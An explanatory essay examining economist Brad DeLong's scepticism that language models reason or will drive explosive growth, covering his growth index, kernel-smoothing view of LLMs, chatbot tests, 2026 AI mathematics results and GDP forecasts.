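# Brad DeLong's doubts about language-model intelligence and AI-driven explosive growth

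## DeLong's account of economic growth before and after 1870

J. Bradford DeLong (born 1960) is an American economic historian who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1993. He worked in the US Treasury from 1993 to 1995. His best-known book, *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), is a history of the world economy from 1870 to 2010. He also writes the Substack newsletter *DeLong's Grasping Reality*, which had more than 48,000 subscribers in the spring of 2026.

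Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. DeLong claims that they are statistical tools and not minds, and that they will not make economic growth explode. He expects AI to add little to measured GDP in the short and medium run, and to fit a pattern of progress of about 2% a year that has held since the 1870s. He bases his claim about growth on a view of history he had worked out before ChatGPT existed.

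### Putting a number on technology

Nobody can look up how good humanity was at making things in the year 800, so DeLong builds an index. In *The False Calm Before Steam* he defines it like this:

technology = average income per head × √population

The income term follows the convention that doubling technology lets a population of fixed size live twice as well. The population term is included because land and other resources are limited, so keeping more people at the same standard of living takes better technology. DeLong uses only the square root of population because extra people also contribute labor and ideas. The growth rate of technology is therefore the growth rate of income per head plus half the growth rate of population.

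DeLong estimates that population rose sixfold and income per head rose 8.8-fold between 1870 and 2010. Multiplying 8.8 by the square root of 6 (about 2.45) gives a rise of about 21.5-fold. He describes this as growth of 2.1% a year, though a 21.5-fold rise over 140 years is closer to 2.2%.

The square root is a choice, and DeLong says he would drop it for a better idea. The historian Emily Klancher Merchant (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Utopia*, called the index "a totally made-up metric". That seems fair as a comment on its precision, but it does less to weaken the claim that growth changed sharply around 1870. The same figures give growth of 1.6% a year if population is ignored and 2.8% if it is counted in full, and both rates are far above anything earlier. The choice does affect DeLong's 2% figure, which is neither the growth of income per head (1.6%) nor the growth of world output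 (2.8%). Forecasts of explosive growth are usually about world output, so they are not directly comparable with DeLong's figure.

DeLong gave the whole sequence of rates on 18 February 2026, in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*. The doubling times below follow from his rates.

| Period | Technical progress | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming (about 48,000 to 8000 BCE) | 1% per millennium | 70,000 years |
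| Bronze Age to classical antiquity (to about 200 CE) | 3% per century | 2,300 years |
| 200 to 800 | apparent decline | none |
| Middle Ages (about 800 to 1600) | 10% per century | 730 years |
| Commercial age (from about 1600) | 25% per century | 310 years |
| Industrial Revolution (to 1875) | 100% per century | 100 years |
| Since 1875 | 2% per year | 35 years |

For the remote past, even the inputs are guesses. In *Theories of Economic History III*, a lecture at Oxford, DeLong (2026) calculated a growth rate of under 1% per century between 70,000 BCE and 3000 BCE, based on population rising from 5,000 to 45 million and annual income falling from $1,600 to $1,200. The 5,000 are the small group from whom, according to genetic evidence, nearly all living people descend. He also estimates that the wider population that left us some of its genes numbered 400,000, and starting from that figure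 would halve the growth rate.

The later figures also vary. A week before the February post, DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, gave 8% per century for the Middle Ages, 20% for the commercial age and 80% for the Industrial Revolution, and called such numbers "not just empirically but conceptually shaky". *The False Calm Before Steam* gives 0.33% a year, or 39% per century, for the Industrial Revolution.

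The growth rate for the Industrial Revolution is 39%, 80% or 100% per century depending on the post, and the choice changes how large the next acceleration looks. At 100% per century, or 0.7% a year, the rise to 2% after 1875 is a tripling, about the same size as the step before it. At 39% per century, or 0.33% a year, the rise is sixfold, while the step before it, from 0.17%, was only a doubling. The 39% series does have jumps as large in proportion around 3000 BCE and 800 CE, but both left progress below 0.06% a year. The first version looks like a series of similar accelerations, which some forecasters extend to predict explosive growth. The second, at least from 1500 on, looks like one large acceleration followed by a long period of steady growth, which is how DeLong usually describes it. In a 2022 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brad DeLong on Intellectual and Technical Progress*,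 he called growth of 2% a year "completely unprecedented", even compared with the British Industrial Revolution.

### Why early progress produced people

Technology improved for thousands of years, but most people stayed poor. DeLong gives the same explanation Thomas Malthus gave in 1798, that when life gets easier, more children survive, which leaves less land for each of them.

Farming is his main example. In the Oxford lecture, DeLong guesses that hunter-gatherers lived on the equivalent of $1,600 a year and early farmers on $1,200. Farmers were shorter and worse fed, but they did not have to walk ten or twelve miles a day carrying infants, so more of their babies lived. The population grew until land ran short, and the resulting poverty then killed off the extra survivors. The population settled at a much higher level, with a lower standard of living. In *WEEK 2*, notes for his graduate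 course, DeLong (2026) dates this regime, in which the population grew but lives did not improve, from about 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

By DeLong's index, if technology improves by 3% a century, population growth of 6% a century, or about 0.06% a year, absorbs the entire gain. People living at the time would not have noticed growth that slow. If technology improves by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 4% a year to absorb the gain. That is nearly twice the fastest rate the world has ever reached, so living standards have to rise.

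DeLong's second explanation for why progress itself was so slow is that, after about 3000 BCE, most societies were run for the benefit of an elite that took roughly a third of the crops and crafts. People judged ideas by whether they helped the elite take its share, so an idea could succeed without being true or making anyone more productive.

### What changed in the 1870s

DeLong dates the break in economic growth to about 1870, a century later than most people, who would place it at the arrival of steam engines and cotton mills. His case, in *The Hinge of Human History*, starts from John Stuart Mill, the leading economist of his day. Mill wrote in the 1840s that it was doubtful whether all the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily work, and he kept the sentence in the 1871 edition. The wage data give him some support. Robert Allen and colleagues estimated that workers' real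 wages in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing were substantially lower in 1870 than 150 years earlier, while London's were perhaps slightly higher. Gregory Clark estimated that real wages in England rose by about half in the century before 1870, but England was a small part of the world.

DeLong thinks the world before 1870 lacked a routine for inventing. Thomas Newcomen in steam and Richard Arkwright in textiles each worked in one narrow line of business, until Thomas Edison and the industrial research laboratory made invention itself a business. *Slouching Towards Utopia* names three things that arrived together around 1870: the research laboratory, the modern corporation, and a global economy connected by steamships, railways and telegraph cables. The laboratory produced new techniques, and the other two gave firms the organisation and markets to use them worldwide. DeLong thinks growth could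 have petered out without these developments, because steam, iron and rail were approaching their technological limits and the very cheap coal they needed was running out.

DeLong's story is plausible, but he asserts much of it. The newsletter The Overshoot, in its review of *Slouching Towards Utopia*, accepted that the world changed in 1870 in a way it never had before, but complained that the book has surprisingly little about how laboratories and corporations brought the change about. Merchant objected that the book treats technology as the main driver of growth without exploring how technology itself changes. This gap matters for AI. If a better way of organising research once multiplied the pace of progress by three or six, someone who expects AI to take over research can ask why that could not happen again, and DeLong's history alone does not rule it out.

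### One-fifth of the economy at a time

The 2% is an average over very uneven parts. In a generation, according to DeLong's February 2026 post, about four-fifths of the economy becomes a quarter more efficient, while the remaining fifth becomes five times as efficient or more. Call the starting level 1:

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 + 1 = 2

The economy doubles in about 35 years, which is growth of 2% a year. The four-fifths of the economy that changes little supplies 20% of the gain, and the fifth that is upended supplies 80%. In *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, DeLong instead uses a thirty-year generation, with growth of about 0.8% a year in the larger part and 5.4% in the smaller. Doubling in thirty years would require growth of 2.3% a year, so the two versions differ slightly.

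A different, though overlapping, fifth of the economy is transformed each time. DeLong's list runs from steam power through applied science, mass production and global supply chains to what he now calls "Attention Info-Bio Tech". *Contra Marx, the Record Since 1870 Is Rotating Upheavals in Leading Sectors* contrasts this pattern with Karl Marx's picture of revolutions that transform the whole economy at once. One reader objected that recent decades fit the thirty-year version badly, because computing has improved far faster than 5% a year, while even 0.8% is hard to find in other sectors, especially transport.

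The 2% already includes the effects of electricity, the car and the computer. If the rule is roughly right, it takes a transformed industry every generation just to stay at 2%, so showing that a new technology will transform an industry is no argument for faster growth. Growth of 10% a year for 35 years would multiply output by 28. For that to happen, either the leading fifth of the economy would have to grow about 135-fold while the rest improved at its usual pace, or much more than a fifth of the economy would have to be transformed at once.

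DeLong treats AI as the latest upheaval in this sequence, this time affecting people who work with words and ideas. His February post replied to the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had written that he could no longer judge medium-term policy because AI might turn out to be one more big invention or might escape human control. DeLong answered that the learned professions now face what other trades faced before them. Elsewhere he compares them to the English stocking-makers of the 1770s, and reckons that people in the affected fifth who carry on in the old way end up with about a quarter of the income they would have expected. He still regards the models as "our tools, not our masters", better ways of getting at the pooled knowledge he calls humanity's Anthology Super-Intelligence. The one-fifth rule cannot establish that the models are only tools, because it describes the effects of earlier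 technologies, and whether AI belongs with them depends on what the models are.

### The 2001 forecast

DeLong has been optimistic about technology before. In August 2001, he and Lawrence Summers presented *The 'New Economy'* at the Federal Reserve's yearly conference in Jackson Hole. American productivity growth had risen from about 1% a year around 1990 to 2% in the mid-1990s and 3% in the late 1990s. DeLong and Summers (2001) considered whether the next figure would be 2%, the average; 3%, the latest; or 4%, if the trend continued. They thought it would probably be 3% or 4%.

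Their argument used a standard formula. If the leading sector has a share *s* of total spending, then

overall productivity growth = *s* × (growth in the leading sector) + (1 − *s*) × (growth in the rest)

Fast progress in one sector lifts the whole economy only if people keep spending a large share of their money on what it makes. The real price of artificial light fell a thousandfold in two centuries, but households did not buy enough extra light to make up for the lower price, so its share of spending shrank. DeLong and Summers expected computers to do better because they are a general-purpose technology, like steam power and electricity. Such technologies are useful in a very wide range of production, gain new uses with each fall in price, and can set off a long transformation of the economy. DeLong and Summers cited estimates that information technology's contribution to growth had risen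 from 0.5 percentage points a year in the 1980s to 1.4 in the late 1990s.

The formula also shows that the one-fifth rule assumes people spend a growing share of their money on the leading sector's output as it gets cheaper. If that share stayed at one-fifth, a fivefold productivity gain in the leading sector and a 25% gain elsewhere would raise overall productivity by about 65%, well short of doubling it.

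The forecast looked good for a few years. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour rose 4.3% in 2002 and 3.8% in 2003, but growth fell to 2.2% in 2005 and 1.1% in 2006. It averaged 3.3% a year from 1997 to 2005 and 1.4% from 2005 to 2018. In *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?*, from the same period as the forecast, DeLong had seen good reason to expect the higher rate to last at least a decade.

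DeLong tried to explain the productivity slowdown by the financial crisis of 2008, but the economist John Fernald found that it had begun before the recession and was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily. In *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000*, DeLong (2014) wrote that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" coming to revise his beliefs. He had expected total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, to grow smoothly, and he could see nothing in Silicon Valley that looked like a collapse. He admitted that perhaps he spent too much time there to believe that so much invention could have so little effect on the national figures. At the *Brookings Productivity Festival*, DeLong (2016) said of the faster growth from 1995 to 2004 that "we hoped that it was a permanent shift", but that it had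 "turned out to be a one-time blip".

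## What DeLong says language models are, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee guessed that language models would need significant changes before they could "reason more effectively about abstract concepts". DeLong called the phrase "utter bilge". He wrote in *Are There Any Full Turing-Class Entities in the House?* (2023) that the models could not reason more effectively because they did not reason about abstract concepts at all, and only predicted a plausible next word.

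His example came from the French royal family. ChatGPT tended to continue "Louis Philippe" with "duc d'Orléans", and "Philippe, duc d'Orléans" with the dates 1640–1701. Both strings are common in its training text. Together they produce a Louis Philippe, duc d'Orléans (1640–1701), who never existed. DeLong said he would be impressed if a model had learned to predict words better by building internal representations of concepts and working with them, so that applying "son" twice gives "grandson". He saw "absolutely no evidence anywhere" of that.

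By April 2025 there was some evidence close to what DeLong had asked for in 2023. The economist Scott Cunningham summarised research in which Anthropic looked inside its model Claude as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, Claude had already activated internal features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit", and it then built the line towards one of them. DeLong (2025), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, granted that this revealed something interesting about how the models work, but thought they were still much too simple for words like "planning" and "reasoning", even as metaphors. Choosing a rhyme in advance is much simpler than working out a family tree, but the program still forms an internal representation early and uses it later. After this, DeLong's case depended less on missing evidence and more on a competing description of how the models work.

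### The function machine

DeLong describes a language model as a "function machine", a term from third-grade arithmetic for something that turns an input into an output. In his fullest account, *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* (24 June 2025), the input is a string of words and the output is a guess at the next word. The training data are a large collection of strings, each paired with the word that actually followed.

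The prompt is almost never in the collection. DeLong puts the number of coherent fifteen-word English sentences at more than a thousand billion billion. In his April post he estimated that a twenty-word string has less than a 0.1% chance of ever having been written before, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. The program therefore cannot look up the answer and has to average what came after similar passages. It is also far too small to store all those passages, so it works from a compressed version that has lost much of the detail. It picks a word at random according to the resulting probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

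Statisticians call this kind of averaging kernel smoothing. The prediction for a new case is an average of the outcomes of similar past cases, and closer cases get more weight:

chance of a word = sum over stored contexts of (weight of the context × share of times the word followed it)

Suppose the prompt is "She poured milk into her" and the program has only three stored contexts. The numbers are invented, and the weights add up to 1.

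| Stored context | Weight | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "He poured milk into his" | 0.6 | coffee 70%, tea 30% |
| "She stirred sugar into her" | 0.3 | coffee 40%, tea 60% |
| "She poured petrol into her" | 0.1 | car 100% |

Coffee gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Tea gets 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36, and car gets 0.10. The program's most likely answer is sensible, even though the prompt was new to it, but one time in ten it will produce a sentence about pouring milk into a car.

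Choosing the weights is harder than averaging. If the program treats the liquid as more important than the grammar, the petrol sentence gets no weight, the other two rise to two-thirds and one-third, and the answer becomes coffee 60%, tea 40%. A real model's "attention" mechanism takes weighted averages over the words of the prompt, and any smoothing across training passages is implicit in billions of numbers adjusted during training, not stored in a table like this one. DeLong locates the models' "Deep Magic" in how they interpolate and in the shape of the training data.

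DeLong explains the main ways of improving a model in the same terms. In *Another Brief Note on the Flexible-Function View of MAMLMs* (April 2025), he describes the training data as internet "dreck" with "veins of gold" in it, and the user's job as landing in a vein. (MAMLM, for "modern advanced machine-learning model", is his substitute for "AI".) For him, prompt engineering means finding words that bring the prompt close to passages by people who knew what they were talking about. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program first searches a chosen set of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, does much of this automatically. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they liked. DeLong treats this as changing how closeness is measured, so that passages that led to bad answers end up far away from everything.

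DeLong says a language model estimates what a typical person posting on the internet would have written next or, with good steering, what a reliable authority would have written. He expected models to do well at summaries, boilerplate, translation, brainstorming and common kinds of code, and thought their impact would probably be about as large as the spreadsheet's. He thought more computing power would make the interpolation finer, but that this improvement very likely had limits.

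### Why does it work so well?

DeLong has always acknowledged the main difficulty for this view, which is that the models do things his intuition says "they should not be able to do half as well as they do", as he wrote in the June post. He likes to quote the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who pairs two reactions, "It's Just Kernel Smoothing" and "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" Researchers had worked on kernel methods for years without getting anything like these results.

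Rafael Kaufmann, a reader who works on a project called Gaia Network, offered an explanation in the comments, and DeLong republished it the next day in *Carving Nature at the Joints*. Kaufmann argued that the world has a simpler structure than the mass of facts about it suggests, so a fairly small number of underlying variables can describe a great deal of it. A good compression of text has to capture those variables, because the people who wrote the text had them in their heads. In the milk example, a program that has learned to separate drinks from fuels has learned something about drinks and fuels. If Kaufmann is right, knowing that a model only interpolates doesn't tell us much about how far it can go, because that depends on the space in which it interpolates.

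Kaufmann also saw a limit to the models, because learning which things cause which is harder than learning which things go together, and in some cases is impossible without experiments. He thought the models partly get round this by interpolating between the many explanations of causes that people have put on the internet. He added that humans learn much of their theory in a similar way, from other people's "little stories".

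DeLong accepted about half of this. He wrote in his introduction that models "must construct internal representations" of the hidden structure of language, a considerable change from "absolutely no evidence anywhere" eighteen months earlier. The hope, he wrote, was that these representations would become an understanding of the world, but "so far, they largely fail". The remaining disagreement is over how well the representations match reality, an empirical question whose answer can change with each new model.

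The description also covers only the first stage of training, predicting text, and this weakness has grown with time. In Krugman's interview *Talking With Azeem Azhar*, Azhar, a technology analyst, explained that the laboratories had begun to train models on tasks as well as on books, with a mathematical reward for success. In the simplest version, the model writes many attempts at a problem with a known answer, a program checks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model is then trained to produce whatever gets the right answer, even if no typical internet writer would have written it.

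DeLong's April 2025 note grouped reinforcement learning with prompting, as ways of moving the prompt to a better part of the training data. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which prompting does not. Shalizi concedes in a footnote to *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that one can deliberately train a model to depart from the distribution of its training text, and that feedback training does this to some extent. The result is still a function from words to words, but that alone sets no limit, because any computer program that reads and writes text, however clever, is also such a function. DeLong's argument for a limit depended on the claim that the function imitates a corpus.

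### A front end to the Anthology Super-Intelligence

Shalizi published that essay on the same day as DeLong's "kernel-smoother" post, by coincidence. DeLong takes from it the positive half of his view, that if the models are not minds, they are a way to get at what other minds have left behind. The idea comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who calls language models a cultural technology. Shalizi defines this as a technology that changes how people pass culture to one another, as writing and printing did. Shalizi, Gopnik, Henry Farrell and James Evans made the case in the journal *Science* in 2025. They argue that when someone uses a chatbot to write a job application, the program connects the applicant with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier applications.

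Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms. The alphabet is one such form, which anyone can learn but few could have invented. Shalizi thinks language models have absorbed nearly all of our formulas and templates, and so offer stored intellect without creative intelligence. He also thinks they have no goals, because an instruction to "be an agent" only produces the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. To him, worrying that they will escape control makes as little sense as worrying that a library card catalogue will.

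Stored intellect, together with the people who use it, makes up DeLong's Anthology Super-Intelligence. DeLong (2025), in *How Many Magics to Human Prosperity*, describes it as "all of us humans thinking together" and says that silicon makes it vastly more capable. He lists five earlier "magics" behind human progress:

- hands, brains and tools
- language
- writing
- coordination through exchange and money
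- science

DeLong wrote that AI might be a sixth, but that it had not yet proved world-changing as the others had. The same week, in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025), he called it astonishing that a "roiling boil of linear algebra" could come so close to passing the Turing test, in which a person exchanging messages tries to tell a machine from a human.

The cultural-technology view explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is weaker at explaining what a model can do with that knowledge, since a mathematician's knowledge also comes mostly from other people's books. Barzun's distinction suggests testing whether a model can add much to the store of intellect, because a system that only gives access to the store should not be able to.

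### DeLong's own trials

DeLong often tests the models, usually on something he needs. In April 2025 he asked ChatGPT to find an edition of Machiavelli on archive.org, and it gave him the wrong address. He published his most elaborate test on 24 February 2026, in *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks*. He wanted the names of the seven champions who fight beside Ser Duncan the Tall at Ashford Meadow, in a story by George R. R. Martin that HBO had just adapted. The question has one right answer, which fan sites list.

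DeLong counted nine failures in a row. The first list was the best, with six of the seven names right, but it replaced Ser Humfrey Beesbury with an enemy, Prince Maekar. Later lists included Ser Willem Wylde, who fights for the other side, and confused two cousins named Fossoway. Asked for the opposing team, ChatGPT got two of the seven names right. When DeLong finally typed in the correct list, ChatGPT replied that he was "very close — but not quite".

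The economist John Quiggin had just reported that OpenAI's Deep Research was becoming like "a well-read junior co-author". DeLong replied that, outside a few specified domains, people who feel this way are fooling themselves. He called this a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

The nine failures are weaker evidence than they look. DeLong cleared the chatbot's memory only once, after the first answer, so the rest came from one conversation in which each wrong list became part of the next prompt. On his own theory, a prompt full of wrong lists should produce more wrong lists. The failures also count against the simplest form of that theory, in which the machine finds the nearest passage and copies it. DeLong points out that the training data must contain many copies of the right list and few of any wrong one, so such a machine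 should have succeeded. The task tested memory for minor characters, which is a poor measure of reasoning. DeLong lists trusting anecdote over controlled experiment among the mistakes people made about Clever Hans, but a single transcript is also an anecdote, as is Quiggin's good experience.

His next reports were more positive. For some time he had been building SubTuringBradBot, a chatbot that answers his students' questions from a database of questions and answers from his own writings. On 17 May 2026, in *Well! I Am Finally Optimistic About the SubTuringBradBot Project!*, he said he could now recommend it for first-line questions. Asked about the Marshall Plan, it gave a fair summary of his views, then listed the four items it had drawn on and the one inference it had added. This fits his theory well, because he wanted retrieval with a thin layer of language on top. He was less pleased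 that a model running on his own computer took three minutes at full power to work out that "What is on the grocery list?" meant sending him a file, which a one-line command does almost instantly.

In July, DeLong (2026) went further in *On-Device Local-Model "LLM Coherence*, calling Google's Gemma 4, which he ran on a laptop, a "disturbingly capable simulacrum of an external brain". He rated it above a Llama model with more than twice as many parameters. He had usually argued that models seem intelligent because so much human language is formulaic. He wrote that he was now questioning that view and needed an explanation of why these systems work so well for so many people.

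One user's trials can show that a model can do a task or that it sometimes fails, but not how often it fails. The failures DeLong found are good evidence that fluent answers can be wrong and that an answer's tone is no guide to its accuracy. They cannot show that a task is beyond language models, because another model, or the same one with a search tool, may manage it the next day. A single success, however, is enough to refute the claim that models cannot do something. Successes therefore count for more in testing the claim that models cannot reason about abstract concepts, and in 2026 the clearest ones came from mathematics.

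### The mathematics of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had found a counterexample. According to the company's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, for infinitely many *n* there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. This contradicts the conjecture because δ is a fixed number above zero and does not shrink as *n* grows. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

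OpenAI gave the model a precise statement of the problem and no research directions, according to *LLM Solves 80 Year Old Math Problem* (2026), a note from the energy research group EPRINC. Mathematicians later checked and improved the proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said that if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation".

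The second case concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on *n* yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three of the variables and can be satisfied in three ways. The task is to find values that satisfy every condition at once. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method needs a number of steps exponential in *n*, even if a clever method can reduce the base. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. If the exponent were √n, for example, a problem with 100 variables would take 2^10, or 1,024, steps instead of 2^100. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

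Neither result looks like an estimate of what a typical writer would say next. Most people who had written about the unit distance problem believed the conjecture, so an average of their continuations would have been another argument for it. Both results also pass the test that Barzun's distinction suggests, since each added something new to the store.

*"Agentic AI" Is a Bonfire of the Tokens*, which DeLong wrote nine days after the OpenAI announcement but not in answer to it, offers a possible reply. He divides progress into bigger models, more data and more runs. He thinks the first two face a ceiling, because training rewards a model for resembling its corpus, not for being smart. He allows that bigger models can still produce "new combinations of old ideas" by learning the structure beneath the text. With more runs, however, a system can try a problem a thousand times, test each attempt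 and keep what works. When the result can be clearly checked, as when code either compiles or does not, this "starts to look uncannily like" reasoning. He insists that the underlying mechanism is the same, and admits that nobody has a theory of where the gains stop.

This reply fits mathematics in some ways. Proof checkers such as Lean accept or reject a formal proof automatically, and anyone can compare a proposed 3-SAT algorithm with exhaustive search on small cases. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that by November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The reply fits the unit distance proof less well, because as far as is known, mathematicians checked that proof after the model had finished. A commenter on the Logic Matters blog post *On the mathematical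 abilities of LLMs* drew the same contrast with a Google DeepMind system that solved nine other Erdős problems, apparently by generating proofs until Lean accepted one.

Repeated attempts also help only if the model is good enough at choosing each step. Suppose a proof takes fifty steps, and a model picks a workable next step half the time. The chance of getting through all fifty is 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion, so a thousand runs will not help. If the model picks a workable step 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9^50, or about one in 200, and a thousand runs should produce about five proofs. Real searches can back up and repair mistakes, which makes the numbers less extreme, but checking can still only select good attempts that the model produces. Picking a workable step in a problem nobody has solved is much of what people mean by reasoning.

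DeLong's ceiling may not apply to formal mathematics and much of programming, for a reason his own post gives. He says that training models on their own output is usually "in‑breeding", but he makes an exception for chess and Go, where programs improved enormously by playing against themselves under fixed rules with a clear winner. These fields also have fixed rules and a clear verdict, so training can reward correct answers and the quality of the internet is no longer the limit.

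These results leave no useful version of the 2023 claim that language models cannot reason about abstract concepts at all. But two theorems cannot refute DeLong's broader judgement, in the May post, that machines far exceed us in many areas, remain "very far from us" in others, and show no sign of being close to general human-level thought. His position as of 5 August 2026, in *Exploring Truly Useful Use Cases for "AI"?* (2026), was narrower and easier to defend. He guessed that all the real uses of language models produce output that takes very little effort to check. He had just asked a model to explain how it chooses its next word. He judged its description of the architecture correct, but the explanation included illustrative numbers, such as a 55% chance of the word "defeated", that the model's own output described as made up.

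## Why DeLong expects a small effect on measured GDP

On 24 June 2025 DeLong published two posts that seem to disagree. The first, *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, groups AI with steam, electricity and the computer, which transformed whole economies but took decades to show up in the statistics. The second, *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet*, which also sets out his function-machine argument, ranks language models with the spreadsheet and "far below microprocessor". These rankings are hard to reconcile because computers run on microprocessors.

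His broader term, MAMLM, removes part of the conflict. It covers language models and systems that target advertisements or classify very large datasets. DeLong guessed that chatbots get 80% of the attention and everything else 20%, though the rest matters a great deal to a company like Facebook. A month later, *Behind the Hype* (DeLong, 2025), an article for the Milken Institute Review, again treated language interfaces and large-scale classification as separate things. On this reading, the whole class could be a general-purpose technology, with language models as one application, much as the spreadsheet was one application of the computer.

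That has limits, because the first post's examples of slow progress are mostly chatbots, copilots and office paperwork, and the second post's forecast of a "minimal impact on measured GDP" is about AI in general. The two comparisons also imply different futures. A general-purpose technology has small effects for years and then large ones, while a spreadsheet's effect is moderate and never grows much larger. They imply the same thing about the short and medium run, the period DeLong's forecast covers.

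By March 2026 DeLong leaned towards comparing AI to the spreadsheet. He wrote in *Rashomon-AI* that MAMLMs, and language models especially, so far looked more like "modest workflow aids" for people who are good with technology than like anything on the scale of electrification. His main example was Chad Orzel, a physicist who is comfortable with code and ought to be an early adopter. Orzel had asked a model to turn about 150 rows of survey answers into a usable table. The model invented names and comments on its first two tries, and produced the table on a later try after some errors. For budgets and staffing, Orzel found that checking the model's answers took nearly as long as doing the work.

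Orzel's administrative tasks are rare and high-stakes, which makes them a bad fit for a tool whose output needs checking, so his experience is weak evidence about programmers who use one all day. DeLong offered "no warranty" for his beliefs and recalled that he had once thought it highly likely that Uber would fail. But his GDP forecast doesn't depend on the models being useless, because he gives several reasons why even a useful technology might barely change measured GDP.

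### Why a useful tool might not raise GDP

The first reason is that companies are slow to reorganize around a new technology. DeLong relies on the economic historian Paul David, who found that American factories took nearly half a century to make full use of the electric dynamo, which dates from the 1870s. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor changed little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could lay out the floor to suit the flow of work, which required new buildings and skills. DeLong thinks companies are at the early stage with AI, adding a chatbot to the customer support page and changing nothing else. He cites a survey finding that only 1% of firms considered themselves "mature" in their use of AI.

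This is a good reason to expect a small effect for some years, but not to expect the effect to stay small, since electricity eventually raised productivity a great deal.

The second reason is that users may get much of the benefit without paying for it. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free gains $30 a month in consumer surplus, which GDP does not count. DeLong expects this gain to be substantial. He calls natural-language interfaces "absolutely wonderful" and thinks a measure based on human welfare would show a large benefit from AI.

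AI can even make a company look less productive. DeLong's example is Amazon, which needs a website, warehouses, trucks and the people who run them. With AI it also needs a language model, data centres and AI programmers, but it still sells the same product. Suppose ten workers deliver 100 parcels a day, and the company hires an eleventh to run a shopping assistant. Output per worker falls from 10 parcels a day to about 9.1. Customers may like the assistant, but statisticians will record a fall in productivity unless they treat it as an improvement in the product.

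The example assumes that AI saves no labour elsewhere in the company. DeLong says measured productivity will rise only if companies need fewer workers for a job, don't have to hire them back to deal with machine-written junk, and find new things to sell. He expects all this to happen eventually, but slowly by the standards of financial markets.

The junk is the subject of his "Silicon Law of Attention Conservation". If everyone can write three times as fast, everyone also has three times as much to read. Let *w* be the share of the working day spent writing, with the rest spent reading. The old day's work now takes

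w/3 + 3(1 − w)

days. This is below 1 only if *w* is above 3/4.

| Share of day spent writing | Writing now takes | Reading now takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 days | 0.30 days | 0.60 days |
| 75% | 0.25 days | 0.75 days | 1.00 days |
| 50% | 0.17 days | 1.50 days | 1.67 days |

Someone who splits the day equally between the two ends up with two-thirds more work. Faster tools make the condition harder to meet. If writing speeds up by a factor of *k*, the break-even share is k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for a doubling and 10/11 for a tenfold gain.

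The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people have to read everything and that AI does not help them read. DeLong lists summarising among the things language models do well. If AI doubles reading speed, the reading term halves and the break-even share falls from 3/4 to 3/7. If it triples reading speed, anyone who writes at all comes out ahead. The law describes a real problem for people who receive many job applications or emails, but a much smaller one for a programmer whose code has to run but doesn't have to be read.

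One reader of the post added that if all competitors get faster together, none can profit from it, so GDP may hardly rise. The reader confuses profit with output. When competition turns lower costs into lower prices, profits can stay flat while real GDP, which adjusts for price changes, rises.

### The estimate of 1% in a decade

To quantify the effect, DeLong adopts the central estimate of MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add perhaps 1% to American GDP in total over ten years. That is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

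The method in Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, comes from a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, then

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He assumes that using AI will be profitable in about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer service agents suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the total cost of these tasks falls by about 15%.

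0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

This is the gain in total factor productivity. Higher productivity also encourages firms to invest, which takes the gain in GDP to about 1%.

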